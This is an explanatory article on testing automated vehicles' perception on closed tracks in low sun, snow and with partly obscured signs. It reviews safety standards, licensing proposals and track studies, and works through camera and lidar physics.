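# Testing self-driving cars on closed tracks in low sun, in snow and with partly hidden signs before they are licensed

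## What is a track test of perception, and why hold one before licensing?

A track test of perception is a trial on a closed road that measures how well an automated vehicle detects and identifies the things around it. Engineers set up a scene with, for example, a dummy pedestrian and a stop sign, add the difficulty they want to study, and drive the vehicle through it several times. They record what the vehicle detected, from how far away, and what it did next. Low sun, falling or lying snow, and signs partly covered by branches or slush are obvious candidates because every maker knows they occur on public roads, and each can make a vehicle's sensors or software fail. An authority can therefore ask for evidence of how a vehicle handles these conditions before letting it drive itself on public roads, much as an examiner tests a learner before granting a licence.

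### The vehicle under test

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated limits, with no human watching the road. A driver assistance system also steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road at all times and remains responsible. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, defines the usual scale of automation, from Level 0 to Level 5, and reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system handles its own failures, and a Level 5 system would have no limits of place or weather.

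Much of the track evidence comes from tests of driver assistance rather than of automated driving systems (ADS). *Challenges for the evaluation of automated driving systems*, a paper by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues from the robotaxi company Waymo, points out that the consumer test protocols cover only some technologies at Levels 0 to 2. The newest American example also concerns driver assistance. Tesla's Model Y was the first car to pass the US government's new benchmark tests for it, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Tesla’s Model Y Passes New Federal Safety Tests* (2026). Such results apply partly to an ADS, because glare affects a camera the same way in either system. But an ADS often has more sensors to fall back on, and when it misses a pedestrian there is no attentive driver to brake instead.

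Most vehicles combine several sensors. A camera can capture colour, lettering and lane paint, but it depends on contrast. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. It gives distance and speed in most weather, but only a coarse outline, and it cannot read signs. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from them. Many ADSs also store a map of lanes, kerbs and signs surveyed in advance.

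Perception is the part of the system that turns sensor data into a list of objects, signs, lanes and free space. Localisation works out where the vehicle is, often by matching sensor data to a stored map. The map complicates testing because the vehicle may obey a sign that is marked on the map but that its camera never detected.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, light, speeds and places that the makers designed the system for. A robotaxi whose ODD excludes snow doesn't have to drive well in it, but it does have to notice when snow begins, or when ice has covered a sensor, and then hand over to a human or stop safely. Engineers may call this ability degradation detection, and a track test can examine it just as well as it can examine ordinary driving.

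### Dangerous without a fault

Vehicle safety engineering developed to deal with failures. The standard ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a software crash. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) added a companion standard, ISO 21448, for vehicles that behave dangerously even though every part works as intended.

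The danger arises when a circumstance in the driving scene activates a weakness in the system. ISO calls the circumstance a triggering condition and the weakness a functional insufficiency. In ISO's own example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on who is driving behind. Nothing in the system has broken, but its recognition was never accurate enough, and some feature of that stretch of road exposed the weakness.

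The weakness can be in the system's performance (a camera with too little range) or in its specification (an uncommon sign that was left out). A vehicle that drives past a half-covered stop sign might have either problem, and the remedies differ. It can also be hard to separate the effects of weather from a breakdown. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns dirt on a radar cover to ISO 21448 and a light detector's loss of sensitivity to ISO 26262, but a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls under both. A test on a new, clean car would miss that last kind of failure.

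ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The work consists largely of moving scenarios out of the right-hand column. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the usual route. A scenario that nobody had foreseen starts in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 when engineers find it, and to Area 1 once they have changed the system and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios because they require different kinds of evidence. A maker has to show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios, but for unknown ones it can show at most that meeting one is sufficiently unlikely, which is how ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of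 Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the aim.

Low sun, snow and obscured signs are known triggering conditions, but a maker may not know how low the sun must be, how heavy the snowfall, or how much of a sign must be covered before a particular vehicle's detection fails. A track is well suited to finding these limits. Engineers can make a condition harsher in steps until detection fails, then improve the system or narrow its operational design domain (ODD) and run the test again.

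The same method does not work for Area 3, because engineers have to think of a scenario before they can build it. They may occasionally learn something from a surprise on the track, such as an unplanned reflection off a wet barrier, but they cannot count on this or use it to estimate how many other surprises remain.

### Track, public road and simulation

A manufacturer can also look for problems by running simulations or driving the car in ordinary traffic. The table follows DGITM's *The use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French transport ministry document that builds on United Nations guidelines for assessing an automated driving system (ADS).

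| | Simulation | Closed track | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Over every parameter | Over many aspects, including some of the ODD | Little |
| Repeatability | High | High, and other sites can reproduce the test | Low |
| Realism | Lower; depends on the models | Real vehicle and sensors, but dummies for people and a limited choice of road layouts | Highest |
| Risk | No physical risk; false confidence if the models are poor | Some, to people on the site | To test staff and the public |
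| Cost | Low per run, once the software exists | High, and slow to set up | High, though DGITM puts it below the track |

For perception in bad conditions, the realism row matters most. A simulator has to calculate how sunlight scatters inside a lens or how snowflakes return a laser pulse, and any error in the calculation affects the result. On a track, the real sensor is exposed to real light. This is also true on a public road, but the same combination of sun and traffic never recurs there. Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, ruled out real roads for scenario tests because nobody can ensure that conditions on the day match the scenario.

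DGITM nevertheless lists poor perception in difficult light or rain among the problems that open-road driving can reveal and that tracks and simulators may represent badly. This is a serious objection to staging weather at all. Whether it holds depends on fidelity, meaning how closely a staged condition matches the natural one in its physics and its effect on sensors, and on transfer, meaning how far a track result holds on public roads. Using a real car guarantees neither. Engineers can wait for natural snow or a natural sunset on an outdoor track, which settles most of the doubt about fidelity, but they then give up much of the control they wanted from a track.

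Simulation, track tests and road driving complement one another. If a vehicle performs similarly in the same scenario in simulation and on a track, engineers have some reason to trust the simulator with the thousands of variations they could never stage. Road driving reveals new scenarios to test in simulation and on the track.

### What a licence covers

A human driver gets one licence. For an automated vehicle, permission can take several legal forms:

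- Type approval is an authority's certificate, given before sale or use, that a vehicle type meets the rules. The European Union requires it for ADSs, and supplements its own tests with the maker's documents on safety. Such documents often take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
- Self-certification leaves the judgement to the maker, who declares that the vehicle meets the standards. The United States works this way.
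- An operating permit allows particular vehicles onto particular roads. Some permits cover only trials, and the Flemish government (2024) has presented guidelines under which European countries could recognise one another's. Others cover a passenger service, and France requires runs without passengers on the actual route before one opens.

A track test could be part of any of these, and the choice affects what the test should include. Type approval covers a vehicle type once, for every road its ODD allows, while a city issuing a permit can test for its own winter conditions.

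### A driving test for machines

The proposal to test self-driving cars the way human drivers are tested is more than a decade old. In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Sivak and Schoettle (2015) argued that cars from different makers would perform differently on the road because their sensors, maps and software would differ. They added that the prototypes of the time performed poorly in bad weather and that nobody had tested them thoroughly in snow.

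Sivak and Schoettle then asked whether self-driving cars should be licensed in stages, as young American drivers are. Teenagers drive first under supervision, then alone with restrictions, then freely, on the theory that practice in easy conditions prepares them for hard ones. The researchers thought this theory fails for machines, because driving by day does not give a car a sensor that works in the dark, and driving in fair weather will not by itself improve its driving in a storm. They saw a use for a restricted licence when the maker sets the limits. A company confident in its car except at night and in snow could have it tested without those conditions and receive a provisional licence that excludes them. After an upgrade, the car would take the unrestricted test.

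This is close to what engineers now do with an operational design domain (ODD), and the argument about practice still holds. A maker can retrain its software on data from dry roads, and some of the improvement may carry over to light snow, but the maker would need a run in snow to find out. Sivak and Schoettle's claim that a vehicle either can handle a situation or cannot is too absolute. Detection tends to worsen gradually as snow thickens, so a licence that excludes snow needs a figure for how much snow counts. They also assumed clean sensors in good working order, which leaves out much of the effect of slush, since it can dirty the sensors.

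The most developed version of the idea comes from Mcity, a 32-acre test site at the University of Michigan with a mock town, traffic signals and robot-carried dummies. *Mcity’s new ABC Test concept would assess HAVs* (Frost, 2019) describes an early plan for a track test that vehicles would take before trials on public roads. *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (University of Michigan, 2023) reports that by 2023 the site was using a two-part assessment on a shuttle bound for Detroit.

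In October 2024, Henry Liu, who leads Mcity, called for a national test that a self-driving vehicle would have to pass before using American roads. Krisher (2024) reported in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver’s test like humans* that Liu wanted the test to check whether a vehicle can turn left without a green arrow, halt at a stop sign, and yield to a small pedestrian. Liu accepted that no test could prevent every crash, but thought a company ready for large-scale deployment should find a basic one easy. The following year, in The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver’s test*, Liu and a colleague, Greg McGuire, proposed Mcity's assessment as the benchmark. The assessment had grown to roughly 50 tests, other sites could run it, and manufacturers would still certify themselves.

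*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in two parts. The Driver Licensing Test uses known scenarios, such as another car cutting in. The team grades each case by how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a crash, compared with how hard human drivers brake in similar situations. The vehicle goes through each case three times and fails the whole test if it has one collision in any scenario. The Driving Intelligence Test looks for unknown hazards by placing the vehicle in simulated traffic where other drivers make dangerous moves far more often than on real roads. To estimate a realistic crash rate, the team weights each run by the probability of its traffic in normal driving divided by its probability in the test.

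Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, passed 6 of the 14 licensing scenarios in simulation and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The second test also showed that the software froze in a roundabout when another car edged in at one particular relative position, a fault nobody had thought to look for.

Neither part varied the weather or the light. The team assumed daytime, sunny or cloudy weather and a 30 mph speed limit. They bypassed Autoware's perception, both on the track and in simulation, and gave the software the true positions of everything around the vehicle, so its scores measure just its decisions. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system, was the only vehicle that relied on its own sensors. It passed all ten of its cases, which came from two scenarios at about 20 mph.

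The omission follows from the team's purpose, since they define behavioural safety as what remains to be tested once a system detects things correctly. They also cite a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes were not preceded by unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour, and take it as a reason to examine ordinary driving. That figure is weak evidence against testing in snow or glare. If vehicles do most of their miles in fair weather, most of their crashes could happen there even if the risk per mile is higher in snow or glare.

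## What does a low sun do to a vehicle's sensors, and what have track tests shown?

A low sun shines almost straight into a forward-facing camera, from the same part of the view as the road, the traffic lights and the car in front. Glare affects human drivers too, and *GLARE* (Gray, Moraes and colleagues, 2022) cites an American government report that linked it to as many as 9,000 crashes a year. Engineers understand fairly well how the sun spoils a camera image. They know much less about how badly vehicles then drive, partly because researchers who set out to test glare on a track did so when the sun was high.

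### What happens inside the camera

Each pixel converts the light it collects during the exposure into electric charge, and it can hold only a limited amount. A full, or saturated, pixel records the same white whether the light just reached its limit or exceeded it a thousandfold. Software cannot recover detail from a saturated patch because the sensor recorded none.

A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the faintest light it can record in one image. Engineers usually give it in decibels, as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A pixel that can hold 10,000 electrons and has 5 electrons of noise has a range of 2,000 to 1, or 66 decibels. On a clear day, the sun's disc a few degrees above the horizon has a brightness of roughly 100 million candelas per square metre, while a dark coat in the shade might have 100. That is a ratio of a million to one, or 120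 decibels. If the camera shortens its exposure to suit the sky, the coat is lost in the noise, but a longer exposure turns everything near the sun white.

High-dynamic-range sensors narrow this gap. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, simulated an automotive sensor in which every pixel has a large light detector and a small one with a hundredth of the sensitivity. The small detector keeps recording after the large one is full, which can add up to 40 decibels at the bright end of the sensor's range. In a simulated tunnel, the large detector saturated at the opening, but the combined image kept its contrast throughout. In a night scene, the design made a motorcyclist near bright headlamps easier to see while keeping a deer in the dark visible. The team did not simulate a car facing the sun. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025)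 instead uses pixels that start again from zero when they fill up. It found that, without retraining, a standard object-detection model did better on these images than on ordinary ones in extreme conditions.

Most of the harm a low sun does to a camera image comes from flare, which is sunlight that spreads over the rest of the image. Even a perfect sensor would record flare, because the light is already misplaced when it reaches the sensor. The sun's disc is half a degree wide, or about 20 pixels in a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 50° view, so if only those pixels were saturated, little would be hidden.

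Scattering causes part of the flare. A lens turns each point of light into a small pattern, the point spread function, and the image is the sum of these patterns. Liu and colleagues calculate the pattern as P = |F(a·e^(iφ))|², where F is the Fourier transform, φ describes the lens's focusing errors, and a describes what obstructs the light, including the edge of the aperture, dust and scratches. The outer part of the pattern is very faint compared with its centre, too faint to notice for most objects, but the sun is so bright that the outer part of its pattern can be brighter than a pedestrian in the image.

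Light reflecting between the surfaces of the lens causes other kinds of flare, including bright spots known as ghosts. With modern coatings, each surface reflects less than 1% of the light, and light has to reflect at least twice to reach the sensor as a ghost. Liu and colleagues therefore put a typical reflection below one ten-thousandth of the source. One ten-thousandth of the sun's brightness would still be 10,000 candelas per square metre, compared with their figure of about 3,000 for a daytime sky, although a ghost is usually out of focus, which spreads its light over a larger area. Reflections may be stronger in many vehicles. According to *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), their cameras typically have simpler lenses without anti-glare coatings, because of cost and size.

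Scattered and reflected light can also cover the image in a haze, which *Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) calls veiling glare. Suppose a sign is twice as bright as its surroundings, with a brightness of 400 against 200. If the haze adds 2,000 to both, they become 2,400 and 2,200, and the sign is only 9% brighter. Software can estimate the haze and subtract it, but the random noise that came with the extra light stays in the image.

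### Dirty glass and wet roads

Light reaching a camera behind the windscreen also passes through whatever is on the glass. *Toward Real Flare Removal* (2023) lists dust, scratches and grease among the causes of scattering, and notes that protective glass adds its own reflections. A film of dirt too faint to notice under a grey sky can become bright when the sun strikes it from ahead.

AAA (2021), the American motoring organisation, put bugs and dirt on the windscreens of cars with lane keeping and automatic braking, and found little effect. Simulated rain had a much larger effect, with cars crossing a lane marker in 69% of the runs. AAA compared dirty windscreens with clean ones, but not with and without the sun ahead, so the result is reassuring about dirt in ordinary light but does not show what dirt and a low sun do together.

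A wet road can reflect a low sun into a vehicle's camera. A film of water reflects about 2% of the light from a sun 60° above the horizon, but about 35% from a sun at 10°. The reflection appears as far below the horizon as the sun is above it. With the sun at 10° and a camera 1.3 metres above the ground, it lies about seven metres ahead of the camera, on the lane markings that the vehicle needs. Paint and asphalt then both shine, and the contrast between them can disappear.

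*Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) warns that lens flare can hide pedestrians and cars, and that detection software can mistake the artefacts it leaves in the image for objects. The paper suggests that flare may be unavoidable when the sun is low, whatever manufacturers do to the lens.

False objects can be as disruptive as missed ones. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) tested navigation from depth measurements, apparently with a small robot, at three levels of glare. Without glare, the standard method always reached its goal. In the worst glare, it succeeded in 28.6% of runs and made nearly seven emergency stops every ten metres because it kept detecting obstacles that did not exist. A method that gave less weight to unreliable measurements succeeded in 91.4% of runs.

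### Lidar, radar, and what only a camera can read

Lidar emits near-infrared light, but sunlight contains the same wavelengths. The detector receives this background light along with the returning pulse, and random variation in the background can hide a weak echo or look like one. The echo from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance, while the noise grows with the square root of the background light. So where sunlight is the main source of noise, the maximum range varies inversely with the fourth root of the background, and halving the range takes sixteen times as much sunlight. Makers reduce the background with filters that pass only a narrow band around the laser's wavelength, but the sun can still blind the few beams that point directly at it.

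A low sun usually reduces a lidar's range somewhat, whereas it could make a camera lose a whole region of the image. The sun direction that causes trouble can also differ between the two sensors. When the sun is behind the vehicle, the camera may have excellent light, but the objects ahead reflect more sunlight into the lidar.

A low sun barely affects radar. Most car radars work at around 77 gigahertz, where the sun gives off very little radiation compared with the radar's own signal. A vehicle with radar and lidar should still detect the car in front when its camera cannot.

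Neither sensor can distinguish a red light from a green one. When the sun is behind a traffic light, the light is a small lamp in the brightest part of the image, and even slight veiling glare can drown its colour. When the sun is behind the vehicle, it can shine into an unlit lamp and make it look lit. A sign with the sun behind it is in its own shadow. Its reflective coating helps with headlamps at night but not here, because it sends light back towards the source. A stored map can help, since the vehicle can slow down if it fails to find a traffic light that the map shows ahead.

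Gray and colleagues measured how real sun glare affects sign detection. They drove around Orlando, Florida, with dashboard cameras and collected about 40 hours of video. Only 18 minutes showed a sign and sun glare together, and from those they took 2,157 images. They scored several detectors from 0 to 100 on how well each found, labelled and outlined the signs. Detectors trained on a standard American collection of images without glare averaged 19.4. The average rose to 39.6 with training on glare images, and to 42.3 with training on a mixture of both.

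Some of this gain may be unrelated to the sun, because the glare images for training and testing came from the same few cameras. But even the best average is low, which suggests that more training data alone will not solve the problem. As the 18 minutes show, a maker who waits for glare in ordinary traffic will collect very little of it per hour of driving.

A vehicle could also use degradation detection, noticing the glare and responding to it. Esfahani (2021) explains in *Robust Glare Detection* that a general method is hard to build because the same glare looks different depending on the camera, its shutter speed and its exposure. A test result from one camera is therefore weak evidence about another, and a software update to the exposure settings could make an old result obsolete.

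### How long the sun stays low

A test team can calculate in advance when the sun will be at a useful height. The formula is

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

where h is the sun's elevation above the horizon and φ is the latitude. The declination δ is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead, which varies from 23.4° south in December to 23.4° north in June. The hour angle H is zero at solar noon and grows by 15° an hour.

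At the equinox δ is zero, and the formula simplifies to sin h = cos φ cos H. At a track at 42° north, roughly the latitude of Mcity's site in Michigan, the sun drops to 15° when cos H = 0.259 / 0.743 = 0.348, which gives an hour angle of 69.6°. It sets at an hour angle of 90°, 20.4° later, so it is below 15° for about 80 minutes before sunset and another 80 after sunrise.

The lane must also point at the sun, and the sun's bearing changes with the season. These figures for 42° north ignore the slight bending of light by the atmosphere:

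| | Elevation at noon | Afternoon time below 15° | Compass bearing during that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwinter | 25° | 109 minutes | 217° to 238° |
| Equinox | 48° | 82 minutes | 256° to 270° |
| Midsummer | 71° | 89 minutes | 288° to 302° |

A straight lane that points due west lines up well with the setting sun around the equinoxes but poorly in December. Clouds reduce the testing time further, and so does keeping the sun's height roughly constant. At the equinox, the sun takes only 27 minutes to sink from 10° to 5°, which is enough for six or seven runs if each run and return takes four minutes. A lamp can replace the sun at any hour, but it is less realistic.

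Simulated tests don't have to wait for a low sun, but testers must set its position correctly. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a catastrophic failure to recognise an altered stop sign in "severe sun glare". The simulated sun was directly ahead at an elevation of −10°, which is below the horizon, where a real sun could not cause glare. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the effects of low sun, whatever caused it.

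Standard test procedures mostly avoid low sun. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), in the tests described below, defined normal conditions as a sun more than 15° above the horizon and more than 2,000 lux of light. The elevation limit is needed to exclude a low sun, because a clear sky can give more than 2,000 lux with the sun at only 5°. Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer safety programme, also requires 2,000 lux for its daytime braking tests and tells testers not to drive towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight. The American procedure for testing forward collision warnings excludes runs towards a sun at 15° or less if the sun washes out the camera's image.

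These exclusions make sense for comparing cars, since a rating should not depend on the time of day a car was tested, but they allow a car to get the top rating without being tested facing the sun. Even *ADAS Reliability against Weather Conditions*, which measured automatic braking in natural rain, snow and darkness, used "sunny and bright" as its optimal baseline.

### Wet pavement in an Ohio summer

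In July 2020, the FHWA tested two production cars with driver assistance at a proving ground in Ohio. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, by Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz, describes the results. Vehicle A had one forward camera and a radar. Vehicle B had eight cameras, a radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors. Each car drove each scenario at least seven times in each condition, at 45 mph with lane centring and adaptive cruise control on.

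The tests used four scenarios. In the first, traffic barrels guided the car across a solid line into the next lane. In the second, painted markings closed the lane. In the third, brake marks veered away from the lane, and in the fourth, a lane line disappeared for more than 100 feet. For the glare runs, the team wetted the track with a water truck in daylight, then wetted it again at night and set up bright overhead lights. The table gives the number of successful runs.

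| Scenario | Vehicle | Dry, day | Wet with sun glare, day | Wet with lamp glare, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrels | A | 0 of 8 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| | B | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Lane closure | A | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
| | B | 0 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Brake marks | A | 8 of 8 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| | B | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 |
| Missing line | A | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
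| | B | 11 of 11 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |

Neither car did worse in daytime glare than on the dry road, and both did better in the lane closure. Vehicle B strayed slightly over the solid line there in all nine of its wet daytime runs, but it had crossed the line by more than five feet in every dry run. Clouds covered the sun during two of Vehicle A's wet runs, and its behaviour did not change. Yet the report lists an "inability to follow pavement markings during daytime and nighttime glare conditions" among its key findings. Its counts support this for the night, when darkness, water and lamps acted together, but give almost no support for the day.

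The runs tested wet pavement in strong daylight, with the sun outside every camera's view, so they do not show that glare is harmless. The team ran the daytime glare tests between 11:00 and 14:00 in early July, when the sun at that latitude is more than 50° high. (The report gives sun angles of 166° and 223°, which can only be compass bearings.) A flat film of water reflects just 2 or 3% of the light from a sun that high, and the mirror image lies about a metre in front of the camera, where the bonnet hides it. Rough asphalt throws some light forward, and the team reported glare on the pavement, but the reflection was far weaker than it would have been at 5 pm in October. The better results may have come from wet asphalt being darker and making the paint stand out, or from ordinary variation between runs.

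### Driver alerts and the position of the sun

Researchers at Duke University looked for an effect of the sun in two North Carolina studies of cars with driver assistance. The first, *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020), used three rented Teslas of the same model and year. In one test on a closed track, the cars steered themselves at 35 mph into sharp curves where the lane markings ended. The researchers recorded how far each car went before its first request for the driver to take over. That request came about 120 feet into the curves in five of the 30 runs, about 640 feet in fifteen, and about 1,250 feet in ten.

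The sky was somewhat brighter in the five runs with early requests, and the sun's bearing was different. Both differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06 for brightness and .08 for bearing). One car made all five early requests, and it had different software and a different computer from the other two, so the sun may have had no effect. The cameras that measured the brightness also adjusted their own exposure, which hides part of any real difference. The sun was also not low. Its average bearings in the two groups, 189° and 212°, are those of early afternoon, when the sun in North Carolina in March is more than 40° above the horizon.

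The second study did include a low sun, but on a public motorway. In *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022) drove six cars, three each of two models, along 4.5 miles of an east–west road at 70 mph. The sun was between 4° and 20° above the horizon for half of the 240 runs and above 40° for the other half. This time the researchers locked the exposure of their cameras and fixed a light sensor to the outside of each car. They counted how often the car prompted the driver to put their hands on the wheel.

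Model A's alerts showed no link with the sun. With the sun visible ahead, Model B gave 121 alerts when the sun was low and 44 when it was high, a highly significant difference. Cummings and colleagues suggest that Model B detects the higher risk and warns the driver more often.

The totals make this doubtful. Model B gave 317 alerts in low sun and 292 in high sun, counting all alerts whether or not the sun was in view. They came at an almost fixed interval of about 34 seconds. When alerts are that regular, the number that coincide with a visible sun depends mainly on how long the sun is visible, and a low sun is more often in a forward camera's view. Model A should show the same pattern but doesn't, perhaps because trees, clouds and the times of its runs differed. A better analysis would divide the number of alerts given with the sun in view by the minutes of driving with it in view.

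Hands-on-wheel alerts measure perception only indirectly. Loss of steering assistance is a more direct measure, and it happened only twice in the study, both times with a high sun. This is some evidence that the cars can follow clear lane markings in low sun, although they had the low sun ahead of them in only about 60 of the runs. It is not evidence of how well they detect traffic lights, signs or pedestrians.

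The same researchers also tested pedestrian detection on a closed track, by pulling an inflatable dummy across the road in front of the six cars at 40 mph. Model A detected it in none of 120 runs. Model B displayed a pedestrian in 122 of 123 runs and braked in 103. But all the runs took place with the sun above 40°, so they don't show how a low sun affects pedestrian detection, where the comparison would have been most useful. A repeat would need to use the same individual cars in both kinds of light, because one of the three Model B cars recognised the dummy some 70 to 100 feet later than the other two. A team that tested one car at noon and another at sunset could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of glare.

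## How do vehicles cope with partly hidden signs, and how is this tested?

A branch hanging in front of a sign hides part of it from the camera, even if the camera is working perfectly and the light is excellent. Radar and lidar cannot supply the missing information, because they cannot read the sign either. The system has to rely on what is still visible (the outline, some colour, perhaps one digit) and on its stored map. Production cars have done very badly with half-covered signs on a track, and the European Union's test of speed-limit recognition does not include such signs.

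### From pixels to a speed limit

A typical system reads a sign in four steps. Detection finds the patches of the image that probably contain a sign. Classification assigns each patch to a type, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Tracking links the patches from successive frames, so the system can combine many uncertain readings of one sign. Finally, the system checks the result against the stored map and works out which rule applies. A partly hidden sign can cause a failure at any step. If leaves break up the outline, for example, the detector may miss the sign, and the classifier then never receives the patch, however accurate it is.

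A camera with 1,920 pixels across 60° has 32 pixels per degree. A sign 0.75 metres wide spans 0.72° at 60 metres, so it is only about 23 pixels wide in the image. At other distances, its width in pixels is roughly 1,375 divided by the distance in metres. The table is for a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), a camera recording 30 frames per second, and a sign four metres to the side. The sign leaves the camera's view about seven metres before the car reaches it.

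| Distance | Width of the sign | Width if half is covered | Frames left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 14 pixels | 7 pixels | 140 |
| 60 m | 23 pixels | 11 pixels | 80 |
| 40 m | 34 pixels | 17 pixels | 50 |
| 20 m | 69 pixels | 34 pixels | 20 |

If the digits on a speed-limit sign are 0.3 metres tall, they are nine pixels tall at 60 metres, and their strokes are one or two pixels wide. At that size, it matters a great deal which half of the sign is covered. If the left half of a "50" is hidden, only half the red ring and the zero are visible, which fits any limit that is a multiple of ten. If the right half is hidden, the 5 is still visible, which is enough to identify the limit in a country that has no limit of 5. If the lower half is hidden, a 30 and an 80 look much the same.

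*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take in an image and answer in words, on signs at seven levels of visibility, from 100% down to 10%. Each sign is covered in two ways. One uses a rectangle that rises from the bottom edge, as if a vehicle stood in front, and the other uses randomly placed blocks. On a no-stopping sign, the rectangle leaves the hours at the top readable until only about 30% of the sign is visible, but a random block can hide them much sooner. A test report that gives only the percentage covered therefore lacks the detail needed to repeat the test.

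Snow stuck to a sign hides the same digits in all 80 frames, so the system's chances of recognising the sign in each frame are not independent. If they were, a 10% chance per frame would make at least one success almost certain. A branch is less of a problem if it hangs some way in front of the sign. If it is two metres nearer the car than the sign is, it shifts by about 0.3 metres across the sign's face as the car drives from 60 metres away to 20. This reveals different parts of the sign, which tracking can combine.

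More frames seem to help in practice. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports results from recordings made in more than 60 countries. The system missed 0.52% of signs in clear weather but 0.27% in heavy snow. The paper attributes this to people driving more slowly in bad weather, which gives the tracker more frames of each sign. This is plausible, since halving the speed doubles the frames, but the result does not show that snow on a sign is harmless. People checked the data manually and may have been unable to identify signs plastered with snow, in which case those signs would not have counted as missed.

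Frames captured late in the approach are also less useful for some signs than for others. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that recognises a stop sign from 60 metres away can stop in time by braking at 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary. If a parked lorry hides the sign until the car is 20 metres away, the car would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is about the limit of good tyres on dry asphalt. The useful measure for a stop sign is therefore detection distance, the distance at which the system reliably recognises the sign. Late recognition matters less for a speed limit sign, because a delay of one second means only that the car drives too fast for that second.

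### What each kind of cover hides

| Cause | What the camera loses | What changes as the car approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves and branches | Irregular pieces of the outline and symbol | The gaps may move across the sign |
| A parked or passing lorry | One side of the sign, or all of it | The whole sign may appear, but late |
| Snow or dirt on the face | The symbol, the colours and the reflection of headlights; most of the outline survives | The same parts stay hidden |
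| Fading | Colour and contrast; the outline survives | The image grows, but the colour does not return |
| A turned post | Width, and much of the headlight reflection | The view may get better or worse |

A sign turned by 60° looks half as wide, so at 60 metres it spans the same 11 pixels as a half-covered one, but with all its digits squeezed into them. It may also face the wrong road, so a vehicle could recognise it perfectly and obey a rule meant for other traffic.

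Road authorities cannot avoid all of these causes at once. Adamson (2022) describes two of the trade-offs in Britain's official manual on traffic signs. Signs mounted low catch more light from headlamps but also more spray and dirt. Signs set well back from the carriageway are safe from passing vehicles, but vegetation is more likely to hide them. Overhead signs avoid many of these problems. *Traffic Sign Characteristics for Machine Vision Safety Benefits* (Kassing, Gibbons and colleagues, 2024), a study of camera images from roads in Virginia and North Carolina, found that heavy traffic frequently blocked the view of roadside signs, whereas only a very tall vehicle could hide an overhead one.

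Dirty signs may be a bigger problem for vehicles than signs hidden by leaves. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Factors Influencing Traffic Sign Recognition Based on Multi-Sensor Perception Data*, drove instrumented vehicles through six crash hotspots in Shanghai and trained a model to predict which signs the vehicles would fail to recognise. A sign's cleanliness mattered most to the prediction, followed by fading, with blockage, lighting and position further behind. This ranking depends on how common each problem was on those roads as well as how much it hindered recognition, so a leafy rural road could easily produce a different order. The result is still a reason to test vehicles on dirty and faded signs as well as signs blocked by branches.

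Some road signs are designed to be recognisable even when partly hidden. In most countries only the stop sign is an octagon and only the give-way sign is a triangle that points down, so a driver can recognise either under a layer of snow. Speed limit signs in much of the world are all the same circle, and without its digits a sign shows only that some restriction applies. Software can use shape too. *Traffic Sign Detection Related to Weather Variations* added simulated rain and snow to videos filmed in clear weather, and found that a standard detector coped best with high-contrast signs that had distinct shapes.

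Shape helps less at a distance, though. The corners of an octagon extend only slightly beyond a circle of the same width. In the example above, the difference is about one pixel at 60 metres, and a ragged edge of snow could easily hide it. At 30 metres it is two pixels, but by then a car travelling at 20 metres per second would have to brake hard.

### The stored map as a backup

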